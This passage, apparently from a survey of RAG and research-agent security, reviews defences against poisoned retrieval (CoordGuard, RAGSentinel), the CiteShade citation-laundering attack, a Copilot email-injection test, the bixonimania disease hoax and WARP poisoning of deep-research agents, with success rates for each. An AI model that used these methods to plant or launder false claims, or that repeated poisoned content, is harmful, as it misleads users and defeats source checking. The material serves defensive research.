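When set to remove a group every time, CoordGuard found one for 90 percent of harmless questions and 92 percent of poisoned ones. The scaling step probably contributes to the high rate for harmless questions, because it compares each pair only with other pairs for the same question, and some pair will nearly always stand out. In 80 percent of the harmless cases where CoordGuard lowered accuracy, it had removed all the passages that supported the answer.

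The threshold is of limited help because the scores of poisoned and harmless questions overlap. Across seven encoders, a randomly chosen poisoned question scored higher than a harmless one 66 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The loss of accuracy also varied by dataset. On HotpotQA, always removing a group reduced ASR from 73.5 to 30.9 percent and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

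CoordGuard seems to respond more to documents about the same subject than to documents that agree on an answer. Li and colleagues tested it with passages that supported the same false answer with incompatible invented evidence. These misled the undefended system more often than the standard passages did (67.8 against 55.8 percent), but CoordGuard held ASR to 14.4 percent. Even passages that each gave a different wrong answer formed groups. Choosing the group by relevance alone stopped slightly more attacks than choosing it by the full score.

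The choice of documents still matters, since removing the same number at random left ASR at 46.9 percent. But the documents most relevant to a question are also the most likely to contain a genuine answer.

### A lone false document, and RAGSentinel's opposite approach

CoordGuard removes only groups, so it cannot remove a poisoned document that has no links to others. It may even remove a group of genuine documents and leave the poisoned one with less competition. In the controlled test, ASR with CoordGuard was 21.3 percent when the top five contained one poisoned passage, 6.7 percent with two and 8.1 percent with three.

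The rate for one passage was still less than half the undefended rate of 48.4 percent. In many cases, the poisoned passage was probably similar enough to genuine ones that CoordGuard removed them together. Li and colleagues did not test AuthChain, whose single document is more elaborate than these short passages.

RAGSentinel, by contrast, assumes that genuine documents form the main group and poisoned ones stand apart. It uses a separate encoder to embed the question alone and then with each document, and takes the difference between the two vectors as the document's effect. It subtracts the average effect to remove what the documents have in common, such as their subject. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the adjusted vectors, which a minority of outliers cannot easily shift. Each document is scored by how much its vector's direction differs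 from the directions of the median and its nearest neighbours. The generator receives at most half of the documents, rounded up, starting with those closest to the consensus.

Quan and colleagues prove that this selection contains no poisoned documents if the gaps between documents are large enough and three main conditions hold: poisoned documents are a minority, genuine documents have similar effects, and every poisoned document is clearly separated from every genuine one. The last condition assumes much of what a defender would want to establish, that the encoder represents false claims differently from true ones. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may not hold for every false document.

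With one poisoned document among ten, RAGSentinel lowered PoisonedRAG's ASR from 32–61 percent to 3–11 percent across three models and three datasets. Without an attack, Llama-3.1-8B lost 7 to 15 points of accuracy with the defense, while Mistral-7B lost at most 5. In tests with Mistral-7B, ASR stayed below 14 percent with up to two poisoned documents. With four or more, the system gave the target answer more often than the correct one, even though four out of ten is a minority.

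RAGSentinel and CoordGuard therefore suit opposite situations, but a defender doesn't know in advance how many poisoned documents will be retrieved. If three of the top five agree on 1913, RAGSentinel is likely to treat them as the consensus, while CoordGuard is likely to remove them. If only one gives 1913, RAGSentinel has the advantage. No published test compares the two on the same attack. Neither can determine whether three agreeing documents come from independent sources or a single author.

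### When the false documents are in the index

Li and colleagues' main test favored the attacker because the poisoned passages did not have to get through the keyword search. BM25 selected 50 genuine documents by keyword, the researchers added the three poisoned passages, and Contriever chose the top five from the combined pool.

When the researchers put the poisoned passages in the full index instead, at least one reached the top five in 76.6 percent of cases, compared with 94.1 percent in the main test. All three reached it in 19.9 percent, compared with 52.9 percent. When any poisoned passage was in the top five, the undefended system gave the target answer 51.3 percent of the time, or in roughly 39 percent of all cases. Voting lowered the rate from 51.3 to 41.7 percent, a larger reduction than in the main test, as expected when poisoned passages rarely form a majority. CoordGuard lowered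 it to 17.8 percent when set to always remove a group and to 33.3 percent with a threshold.

An attacker who adapts to CoordGuard can regain some of the attack's effectiveness. Passages written to resemble one another less raised ASR under CoordGuard to 29.0 percent, compared with 55.0 percent without a defence. ASR reached 38.3 percent when the attacker added five passages, enough to fill the top five. Li and colleagues did not test an attack optimised against the complete defended system. Their generators had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the effect of coordinated documents on frontier models remains unmeasured in this setting.

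## False claims credited to trusted sources: CiteShade

The attacks described so far make a false claim look verified inside the documents that the generator reads. In citation laundering, the answer itself credits the false claim to a trusted source. For example, a system might take the date 1913 for the bridge from an attacker's page but cite an encyclopedia that gives 1931. The answer need not mention the attacker's page.

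### How RAG systems produce citations

When a person footnotes a date, the date usually came from the cited source, but this is not necessarily true of RAG systems. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes some systems that write an answer from the model's memory and then search for a document to support it. Others retrieve documents before writing the answer but find the citations in a separate search afterwards. In both cases, the citations cannot record where the answer came from, because the system chooses them after writing the answer.

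In the most common design, according to *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026), the model writes the citations as part of the answer. Each retrieved document has a label, such as a number, and the model predicts which label comes after a claim the same way it predicts any other word. This process doesn't require the label to belong to the document that supplied the claim.

Wallat and colleagues therefore distinguish between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, states it, and then cites a retrieved document that happens to support it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks exactly like a faithful one. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and report that it affected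 up to 57 percent of citations in their experiment.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with an added control. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from five passages, copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. The passage supporting the sentence stayed in the prompt. In one case, the model still correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, but its citation moved from an article about Ledger to a plot summary of a Batman television episode.

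The citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15 percent of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. Without the four added words, the rate was essentially zero. The original experiment counted only cases in which the copied words reappeared in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan found that the same words reappeared in 60 to 74 percent of answers even when they added nothing, so the 57 percent figure may be too high.

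Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based questions. Their test measures how many citations four words can move, which may differ from the share that are unfaithful in ordinary use. They also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. These agents moved their citations about as often, although the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more.

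### What happens inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a short document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of similar structure. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If this made the model more or less likely to start a citation instead of ending the sentence, those values played a part in the decision.

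One of their questions asks for the capital of Uganda. An early layer of the model processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result affects how the model represents "Uganda" in the question. The question had the same wording in both runs, but replacing the values at its word "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. Many components in the middle layers also contributed, and disrupting just one of them could remove more than 60 percent of the citing behaviour.

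The values at the answer itself ("Kampala") were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names and can run in parallel with the process that produces the answer. This could explain how a source on the right subject gets credit for a claim it doesn't contain. For example, an encyclopedia entry about the bridge matches the name in the question regardless of the opening date it gives.

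However, the study covers one small model and mostly uses prompts with a single document, where the model decides whether to cite but not which document to cite. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the same components on HotpotQA, which supplies several documents per question, the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones rose only from 0.1 to 2.4 percent. The components may therefore have more effect on how readily a model cites than on which source it picks.

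### How CiteShade works

Guo's September 2026 preprint describes an attack that exploits this loose connection between answers and citations. The attacker controls one source and chooses a target answer and a genuine source to be credited with it. The genuine source is relevant to the question but contains no evidence for the target answer. The attacker cannot change or remove any other source, and at least one of them still supports the correct answer.

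CiteShade keeps PoisonedRAG's retrieval and generation conditions and adds a third, that the answer must cite the chosen source. In the main version of the attack, a language model writes false articles in an encyclopedic style, and the attacker tries them on a model until one produces the target answer, which took about three attempts per question. The articles contain no instructions, and their perplexity is close to that of genuine text.

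CiteShade influences the citation by exploiting models' tendencies to cite sources in some positions more often than in others and to reproduce source labels that appear in the text they read. Without an attack, Guo's reference model cited the first of three sources in 6 percent of answers, the second in 25 percent and the third in 20 percent. When Guo switched the labels, the model's citations stayed with a label more often than with the text it had originally been attached to.

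These tendencies may be harder to exploit in a real system. Guo's attacker cannot reorder the sources, but the main experiments put the chosen source in the position that the model favours. Guo suggests that attackers can often influence the order indirectly, but did not test this. If a system numbers its sources as it retrieves them, the attacker would also have to predict the chosen source's number. In a separate test, the false articles reached the top five results for 97 percent of questions, but the collection had only about 500 documents.

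### Many false answers, fewer laundered citations

Guo tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of two multi-hop benchmarks, HotpotQA and MultiModalQA. Each question came with three sources, one of which the attacker replaced. The results used only passages and tables, not the images in MultiModalQA. The table gives the results of the main attack on MultiModalQA. An answer counts as laundered if it contains the target answer and cites the chosen source.

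| Model | Chosen source cited, no attack | Chosen source cited, attack | ASR | Laundered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (reference) | 25% | 25% | 68% | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 33% | 91% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 18% | 80% | 9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 33% | 88% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 69% | 85% | 64% |

On the reference model, the attack raised the share of false answers from 1 to 68 percent, but only 13 percent of answers also cited the chosen source. With 100 questions, the margin of error for the 13 percent figure is about 7 points either way. Guo concludes that making a model give a false answer is easier than controlling which source it cites.

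The attack didn't make the reference model cite the chosen source more often. The model cited it in 25 percent of answers with or without the attack. Under attack, 13 percent of answers were false and cited the chosen source, which is less than the roughly 17 percent (0.68 × 0.25) expected if the model's citations were unrelated to whether its answers were false.

The steering still mattered, because a false article without it produced the target answer for 55 percent of questions but a laundered citation for only 1 percent. The model apparently tended not to cite the chosen source when it took its answer from the false article, and the steering brought those citations back to their usual level. The effect was much stronger on Gemma-4-E4B, where the share of answers citing the chosen source nearly doubled.

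The HotpotQA results are harder to interpret because some answers met the definition of laundering even without an attack. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 13 percent without an attack and 19 percent with one. The models may have made some of these errors on their own, and the scoring counts an output that mentions the target answer only to reject it. Guo inspected 22 laundered outputs from the experiments and found that all endorsed the target answer, but no independent annotators checked this.

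A variant of the attack produced the paper's highest laundering rate, 84 percent, on Gemma-4-E4B. In this variant, the poisoned source contains explicit instructions on what to answer and which source to cite, which makes it prompt injection. Without instructions, the rate for the same model was 64 percent on MultiModalQA and 49 percent on HotpotQA. On the reference model, explicit instructions produced the same 13 percent rate as the main attack, but far fewer false answers.

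Laundering also increased when Guo used the system's own prompt to ask the reference model to cite a source for every claim. It rose from 13 to 29 percent for attacks with explicit instructions, and it also rose for the simpler attacks without them. Guo does not report results for the main attack under this prompt.

### Are models that cite more at greater risk?

Guo's main conclusion about the models is that those most inclined to cite are the most vulnerable. This would be a problem for developers, who want models whose answers users can check. The results support the claim only weakly. Gemma-4-E4B had the highest laundering rate under the main attack on both benchmarks, by a wide margin on MultiModalQA but only narrowly on HotpotQA (49 percent, against 42 percent for Phi-4-mini). But three of the other five models cited the chosen source more often than Gemma-4-E4B did when unattacked.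 On MultiModalQA, Qwen3-8B cited it in 60 percent of unattacked answers but had a laundering rate of only 9 percent.

Across the six models, the rank correlation between how often a model cited the chosen source without an attack and its laundering rate is 0.43 on MultiModalQA and 0.31 on HotpotQA (1 would mean identical rankings). With only six models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. The clearest support for a link comes from Qwen2-VL-2B, which almost never cited anything in the expected format and so could hardly launder a citation. Guo notes that Gemma-4-E4B was also the model most inclined to follow instructions. That may explain its results better, although the main attack contains no instructions.

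### Measuring influence by deletion

A wrong citation doesn't establish which source produced the false answer. To measure this, Guo removes one source at a time and calculates how far the probabilities of the model's possible answers shift. The influence of source $i$ is

$$\Delta_i=\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(\cdot\mid Q,S)\,\Big\|\,p(\cdot\mid Q,S\setminus\{S_i\})\Big)$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $S$ is the full set of sources, and $S\setminus\{S_i\}$ is the set without source $i$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

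$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{R(x)}$$

Guo adds up the divergence over the words of the answer and leaves out the citation labels. If the answer cites source $b$, the causal citation gap is the difference between the largest influence and the influence of the cited source:

$$\mathrm{CCG}=\max_i\Delta_i-\Delta_b$$

The gap is zero when the cited source is the most influential one. In the bridge example, suppose the model reads the attacker's page along with a town history and an encyclopedia that both give 1931. It assigns a probability of 0.80 to 1913 and 0.20 to 1931, answers "1913" and cites the encyclopedia. The probabilities below are invented.

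| Source removed | Probability of 1913 | Probability of 1931 | Influence of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town history | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Encyclopedia | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Attacker's page | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.91 |

For the attacker's page, the calculation is $0.80\log(0.80/0.05)+0.20\log(0.20/0.95)\approx1.91$, using natural logarithms. The causal citation gap is $1.91-0.01=1.90$, so the model cited a source that had almost no effect on its answer. If the model had cited the attacker's page, the gap would have been zero.

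High influence doesn't mean that a source supports the answer, because the measure doesn't distinguish between making the answer more likely and making it less likely. Suppose that removing the encyclopedia had instead raised the probability of 1913 from 0.80 to 0.99. The encyclopedia's influence would then be 0.43, even though its text had made the false date less likely.

### How often the attacker's source was responsible

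Guo's strict definition of laundering also requires the attacker's source to be the most influential. Of the reference model's 13 laundered answers, 5 met this test, which lowers the rate from 13 to 5 percent. In 7 others, the cited source was the most influential, and Guo classes those citations as honest.

That label is misleading from a reader's point of view, because the answers were still false and the cited sources did not support them. Influence is measured without regard to direction, so a cited source may have scored highly by pulling the model towards the correct answer. The 5 percent figure better measures whether the attack works as designed, while the 13 percent figure is closer to how often it would mislead someone.

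According to the paper's abstract, the attacker's source caused the answer in every measured case. The table behind this claim covers up to 20 successful attacks for each of several simpler versions, but not the main attack. It also uses a different measure, which tracks only how much removing a source lowers the probability of the target answer. The claim therefore doesn't apply to the main attack's laundered answers.

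### Checking whether the cited source supports the claim

The obvious defence is to compare each claim with the source it cites. Guo had a separate language model do this for the reference model's answers. It rejected 11 of the 13 laundered answers from the main attack and 12 of the 13 from the version with explicit instructions. But it also rejected 29 of 49 answers with citations (59 percent) when there was no attack, and a system that discarded so many of its own answers would be of little use.

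Guo seems to go too far in arguing that such checks cannot solve the problem even in principle because they cover only the cited source, not the poisoned one. A laundered citation points to a source that does not support the claim, which is what a support check is designed to detect. The check can flag the bad citation to the user without identifying the attacker's document. It would not stop a different attack, in which the answer openly cites the poisoned document.

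The false alarms may partly reflect how the test worked. Many came from sentences that only gave the source of information and made no factual claim to check. Multi-hop questions are also difficult for this method, since one source may support only part of an answer that combines two. Some of the rejected citations may also have been wrong, because the reference model answered only 46 percent of the unattacked questions correctly and Guo reports no human review of its citations. The experiment is good evidence against this checker but weaker evidence against support checking in general.

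### Checking which source shaped the answer

Guo's proposed defence, causal source verification, calculates the causal citation gap for each answer with a citation. If the gap is above a threshold, the system removes the most influential source and answers again. Guo sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the gaps in unattacked answers. This threshold was zero for the reference model on MultiModalQA.

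| Attack on the reference model | Laundered answers caught | False alarms | Laundering before | Laundering after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | 76.9% | 6.4% | 13% | 3% |
| Main attack | 46.2% | 15.2% | 13% | 7% |

The defence caught 6 of the 13 laundered answers from the main attack. In the other seven, the cited source was the most influential, so the gap was zero and no threshold could have caught them. A support check could still catch such answers, so the two methods might work better together, but Guo did not test the combination.

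When the system removed a source and answered again, it recovered the correct answer in roughly 40 percent of flagged cases. Accuracy without an attack stayed at 46 percent. The system runs the model one extra time for each source, so a question with three sources takes four runs and one with five would take six. A faster version sometimes used only three runs but caught 5 of the 13 laundered answers instead of 6.

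The threshold did not transfer to other models. On HotpotQA, the 95th percentile of the gaps in unattacked answers was 0.206 for the reference model, 14.7 for Phi-4-mini and 101.8 for Qwen3-4B. With thresholds that high, the defence caught no laundering on those last two models. With a threshold of zero, its false-alarm rate was 28 to 45 percent. Even without an attack, these models often cite sources that weren't the most influential, so a gap is not a useful warning sign. Guo acknowledges that the defence is most helpful in the cases that need it least.

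Guo also tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Laundering rose from 13 to 21 percent before the defence was applied and from 7 to 12 percent after. The defence caught almost the same share of laundered answers (43 percent, down from 46), so the attacker gained by laundering more citations rather than by making each one harder to detect. False answers fell from 68 to 59 percent.

### Citation manipulation in MITRE ATLAS

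MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has included an entry for citation manipulation since March 2025. The entry lists three variants: giving the wrong citation, inventing a citation, and giving the right citation for data that the attacker supplied. CiteShade is an example of the first. Guo's summary adds a fourth, authority bias, which is not in the entry.

ATLAS rates the technique as "Demonstrated" and links it to a test of Microsoft 365 Copilot by researchers at the security company Zenity. Copilot indexed every email in a user's inbox, including unopened ones, so the researchers only had to send an email containing false bank details for a supplier and instructions about what to cite. Copilot could retrieve this email when the user asked for the supplier's details. Zenity Labs describes the attack as a way to hijack a payment without access to a compromised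 account. The test shows that attackers can manipulate citations in a commercial product, but this attack relied on explicit instructions. Guo tested the version without instructions only on small models in the laboratory.

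## An invented disease that reached chatbots and a journal: bixonimania

In 2024, a Swedish research team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg published false claims on the open web about bixonimania, a skin condition the team had invented, to see whether commercial chatbots would repeat them. The condition supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Chatbots soon described it as real, and a paper in a peer-reviewed journal later did too. The team had no access to any system's knowledge base and could only publish text where a search engine or web crawler might find it. Much of the public record comes from a report by Chris Stokel-Walker in *Nature*, published on 7 April 2026, and from Osmanovic Thunström's own account.

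In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, a Scientific American podcast interview, the researcher explains that she wanted to show her students where a language model's information comes from. Developers train many models on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so she planned to put text on the web that she could trace to a chatbot's answer. She expected a claim to carry more weight if it came from a university researcher, so she invented a researcher and a university. She relied on only a handful of mentions.

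### The first reported answer came before the preprints

The name first appeared in March 2024 on the blogging site Medium, where the team published two posts, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Two papers followed on 26 April and 6 May on Preprints.org, a server that publishes studies before peer review. Both listed an invented scientist, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as lead author.

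Microsoft's Copilot was already describing bixonimania as real on 13 April, according to *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. If that date is right, neither preprint can have been the source of Copilot's answer, and a blog post may have been enough to produce it. The date also conflicts with Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, which places the chatbots' answers in the weeks after the team uploaded its fake studies.

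The table collects the reported answers. A dash means that no answer was reported for that period.

| System | April 2024 | March 2026 | After the *Nature* report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | An intriguing and relatively rare condition | – | – |
| Gemini | Caused by too much blue light; see an ophthalmologist | – | Not a real disease |
| Perplexity | Affects one person in 90,000 | An emerging disease | – |
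| ChatGPT | A possible explanation for users' symptoms | Probably made up; a few days later, real | Not a real disease; in another test, not a term it recognised |
| Claude | – | – | Not a real disease |

Smithsonian magazine notes that some of the 2024 prompts named bixonimania, while others asked only about eyelid discolouration from blue light. This makes a large difference to a system that searches the web, because no genuine page contained the word "bixonimania" and a search for it would find mostly the team's own text. In the laboratory attacks, a poisoned document usually had to compete with genuine ones about the same subject.

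When the question described only symptoms, chatbots also suggested real conditions. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis or allergies. After she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses, it would go through other conditions, such as hyperpigmentation, and eventually reach bixonimania. These were test conversations, so they do not show how many patients, if any, received the false diagnosis.

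### Retrieval, training or invention

A chatbot could have produced these answers by retrieving the team's pages when someone asked the question, or by learning the term from those pages in training. It could also have made up a plausible description of an unfamiliar word, especially if the question mentioned eyelids and blue light.

Perplexity's answer is the best evidence of retrieval. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* reports that Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000. Heilig's *BIXONIMANIA & CO* dates Perplexity's answer on prevalence to 27 April 2024. The abstract of the first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), which had gone online the day before, gives the same figure. A model is very unlikely to produce that exact number without a source, and one day is too short to train it on a new paper. The figure may also have been in an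 earlier blog post, since the title of one was about how many people had the condition, but it would still have come from the team.

Copilot could also search the web, and it answered four weeks after the first blog post, so retrieval is the most likely explanation there too. The evidence for Gemini and ChatGPT is less clear. Osmanovic Thunström presents the case mainly as a lesson about training data, although she also mentions that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time. Whether a chatbot retrieved the false claim or learned it in training matters to defenders, because removing a page from a search index stops a system from retrieving it but does not remove what a model has already learned.

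The experiment had no control that could separate these explanations. The team could have invented several diseases, written about only some, and asked every chatbot the same questions about all of them. If chatbots had also described the diseases the team hadn't written about as real, the posts would not have been the cause. The team could also have written blog posts but no preprints for another group of diseases, to measure what the academic format added.

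### What the preprints added

The server received the first preprint on 15 April 2024, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. The page had a DOI (a permanent identifier for scholarly work), ready-made citations for researchers to copy, and a notice that the paper was not peer-reviewed. Osmanovic Thunström says she was surprised that chatbots used the preprints at all, because almost anyone can post one.

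*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* claims that a model could recognise the condition from photographs of eyelids with 92 percent accuracy. Its reference list mixes real research, including a well-known paper by Yann LeCun on document recognition, with invented work on bixonimania. One entry names a "Bixonimania Research Foundation" and links to the team's own blog post on Medium.

The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light increased pigmentation around the eyes by 15 percent, compared with less than 2 percent in the control group. Together, the papers gave the condition a cause, a prevalence, a diagnostic test and experimental support. These claims fit together much as the facts in an AuthChain document do, but were spread over two papers.

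To Vima cites Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, who says that language models are more likely to produce false information when it resembles a medical study than a social media post. The bixonimania case cannot confirm this because, if the reported dates are right, Copilot accepted the claim about the disease when only the blog posts were online.

### The warnings in the papers

The team wanted any careful reader to recognise the papers as fake. Osmanovic Thunström chose the ending "-mania" because it is a psychiatric term and no eye condition would have it. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The table lists other warnings in the two papers.

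| Part of the paper | First preprint | Second preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Title | – | "r-BS design" |
| Abstract | – | Skin types "Q and Z", which do not exist |
| Main text | "this entire paper is made up"; the condition's "fictional nature" | "Fifty made-up individuals" |
| Funding | The Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, for "advanced trickery" | The same foundation |
| Acknowledgements | Ross Geller from *Friends*; a laboratory on the USS Enterprise | Two characters from the comedy *Silicon Valley* |
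| References | One entry labelled "Fictional Reference" | Two articles on bixonimania dated 2023, before the team invented it |

The papers also contain scientific errors, though the team may not have intended all of them. Both define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red. In the second paper, the blue-light group already rated their eyelids as much pinker than the control group rated theirs before the trial began.

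The diagnostic test in the first paper would also be useless for screening the public. It supposedly detects 94 percent of cases and clears 90 percent of healthy people. At a prevalence of one in 90,000, a population of 9 million would include 100 people with the condition. The test would find 94 of them and wrongly flag about 900,000 healthy people, so about one positive result in 9,600 would be correct.

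The server approved the first paper despite all this. Anyone who read either paper in full could hardly have missed the jokes, but the first paper's abstract contains none, and the second's has only the strange skin types. A RAG system that splits papers into passages could easily retrieve only an abstract and give the generator no sign that the study was invented. It is unknown which passages the chatbots read, so the missed warnings are stronger evidence that the people who handled the papers checked them poorly than that a model can't recognise an obvious hoax.

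### The citation in *Cureus*

On 27 November 2024, the peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients at a hospital in northern India. Periorbital melanosis (POM) is dark skin around the eyes. In their discussion, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint.

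None of the study's measurements depended on the invented disease, and the paper does not report diagnosing anyone with it. Patients with severe pigmentation averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild pigmentation. The sentence about bixonimania comes just after an argument that screens contribute to the pigmentation, so it looks like further support.

Banchhor and colleagues also made the claim slightly stronger. The abstract of *Bixonimania* calls for further research into the mechanism, but they wrote that such research was already underway. Comparing their sentence with the preprint would have revealed little else, because the preprint does claim a link with blue light. Their citation was otherwise accurate, but the source was false. CiteShade involves the opposite problem, in which a genuine source gets credit for something it does not contain.

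Smithsonian magazine takes the citation as a sign that scientists had not read the preprint. That is probably right, since the citing sentence could be written almost entirely from the title and abstract. Osmanovic Thunström suspects more generally that academics now rely on AI tools for references they have not read, but it is not publicly known how Banchhor and colleagues found this one. The journal's reviewers and editors did not catch the problem either.

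*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication and only after *Nature* had contacted the journal. Tangermann quotes the retraction notice as citing "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". On 10 April, when the preprints had been online for almost two years, Preprints.org withdrew the second, *Bixonimania*, because of "fabricated and non-authentic content". It has also taken down the first.

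### Circular sourcing

Circular sourcing, in which a claim comes back as apparent support for itself, is older than chatbots. For example, someone might add an unsourced opening date of 1913 to a bridge's Wikipedia entry. A newspaper copies the date, and another editor then cites the newspaper in the entry. The date now has a respectable reference, but its only basis is the original edit.

Bixonimania appeared first on a blog, then in a preprint that linked to the blog, and then in a journal article that cited a later preprint by the same invented author. By the end of 2024, a search for the word could find the blog, the preprints and the article, which might look like separate sources although all the claims came from one team. Osmanovic Thunström believes that chatbots then repeated the claim because of the journal article, and that the article made models treat the condition as more real.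 The experiments on source names make this plausible, but she does not compare chatbots' answers from before and after the article appeared.

Chatbots also make such a circle harder to trace. Wikipedia keeps a public history of each entry, so a reader can check whether the date was there before the newspaper printed it. A chatbot's answer leaves no public record, and it can omit details that would have shown the source was fake, such as a grant from the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

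### How later versions answered

Two years after the first posts, chatbots still answered inconsistently. In March 2026, ChatGPT called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" and then described it as real a few days later. Perplexity was still calling it an emerging disease. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so these isolated answers do not show how often either system made the mistake.

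Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* describes a small retest of Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT after the *Nature* report. None mentioned bixonimania when asked about dark circles or sore, itchy eyes. When asked directly whether the symptoms could be bixonimania, all three said it was not a real disease. About a month after the report, the Hindustan Times writer asked ChatGPT about the term. It did not recognise the word and suggested it might be a misspelling, internet slang or a joke.

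An OpenAI spokesperson told *Nature* that the company's models had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. The retests are weak evidence for this, because by then many online articles explained that bixonimania was a hoax. A chatbot that repeated whatever it retrieved would also have given the right answer. Testing whether newer systems are less likely to repeat false claims would require another invented disease that no journalist had yet exposed.

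## Research agents that read the open web: WARP and DRNoise

A chatbot asked about bixonimania might have run one web search before answering, but a deep-research agent runs many. It splits a question into parts, writes its own search queries, reads the results, decides what to look for next and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research are commercial examples. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), such an agent may search tens or hundreds of times for one report, whereas basic RAG retrieves once per question.

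A research agent's queries vary from run to run, so the attacker cannot write a document to match them. But the agent reads pages that anyone can publish or edit, so the attacker needs no access to a private collection.

The agent chooses its next search from what it has already read, so an early error can affect the rest of its research. If one page says the bridge opened in 1913, more searches for the opening date should find pages that give 1931. But an agent that accepts 1913 early on may look up engineers who worked in that year and never check the date again. *FORGE* (2026) argues that a single early document can steer the research plan in this way and draw more false pages into later rounds.

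Luo and colleagues found some support for this in 3,520 research runs in an offline sandbox. Their planted pages only introduced an invented criterion for comparing the options and gave no instructions. The agents ranked the attacker's option first in 16 to 28 percent of reports.

### WARP: adding text to pages that agents often read

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, May 2026) introduced an attack called WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning). The attacker finds a forum thread or other editable page that keeps appearing in searches on a topic, then adds a short passage promoting something. The page already ranks well, so the attacker doesn't have to compete for a place in the results.

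The researchers first measured how often agents read user-generated pages. They gave three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions in 11 topic clusters, such as cancelling an internet service or choosing antivirus software. User-generated pages made up 17 to 23 percent of the URLs these systems retrieved, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had a user-generated page that turned up for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions. The researchers chose topics where they expected to find user-generated pages, so the share for web questions in general may be lower.

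They also examined the reports that two commercial systems wrote from the live web. User-generated pages accounted for 12.1 percent of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4 percent of OpenAI Deep Research's. An agent can read a page without citing it, so OpenAI's system may still read these pages.

The researchers simulated the attack on the three open systems and published nothing false. When a search returned the target page, their software added about 13 words to the result before it reached the agent. The added words promoted an invented business, product or service. The table shows the results when the attacker altered one page per topic.

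| Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered page reached the agent | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report cited the altered page | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Report named the invented item | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Report named the item, once the page had reached the agent | 51% | 49% | 38% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38 to 51 percent of the reports cited the attacker's content. In the detailed results, that range is the share of reports that named the invented item, counting only runs in which the page reached the agent. Across all runs, the share was 22 to 37 percent. When the attacker altered three pages, it rose to 33–46 percent.

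The attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of search snippets. The researchers added a longer passage to the end of each thread. Although this passage made up at most 4 percent of the retrieved text, between 18 and 31 percent of reports still named the invented item.

Some of the test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers chose target pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider could not see. They also assumed that moderators would leave the added text in place and that the search engine would show it. But they always put the text at the end, which is probably the worst position for an attacker.

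WARP also has an easier goal than most of the attacks in earlier sections. An agent writing a report on Mexican restaurants in Austin can add an invented one without giving up a correct answer. The scoring also counted an attack as successful if the report named the item, even without recommending it. WARP therefore shows that a few words on a public page can reach a report, but not that they can overturn a well-supported fact.

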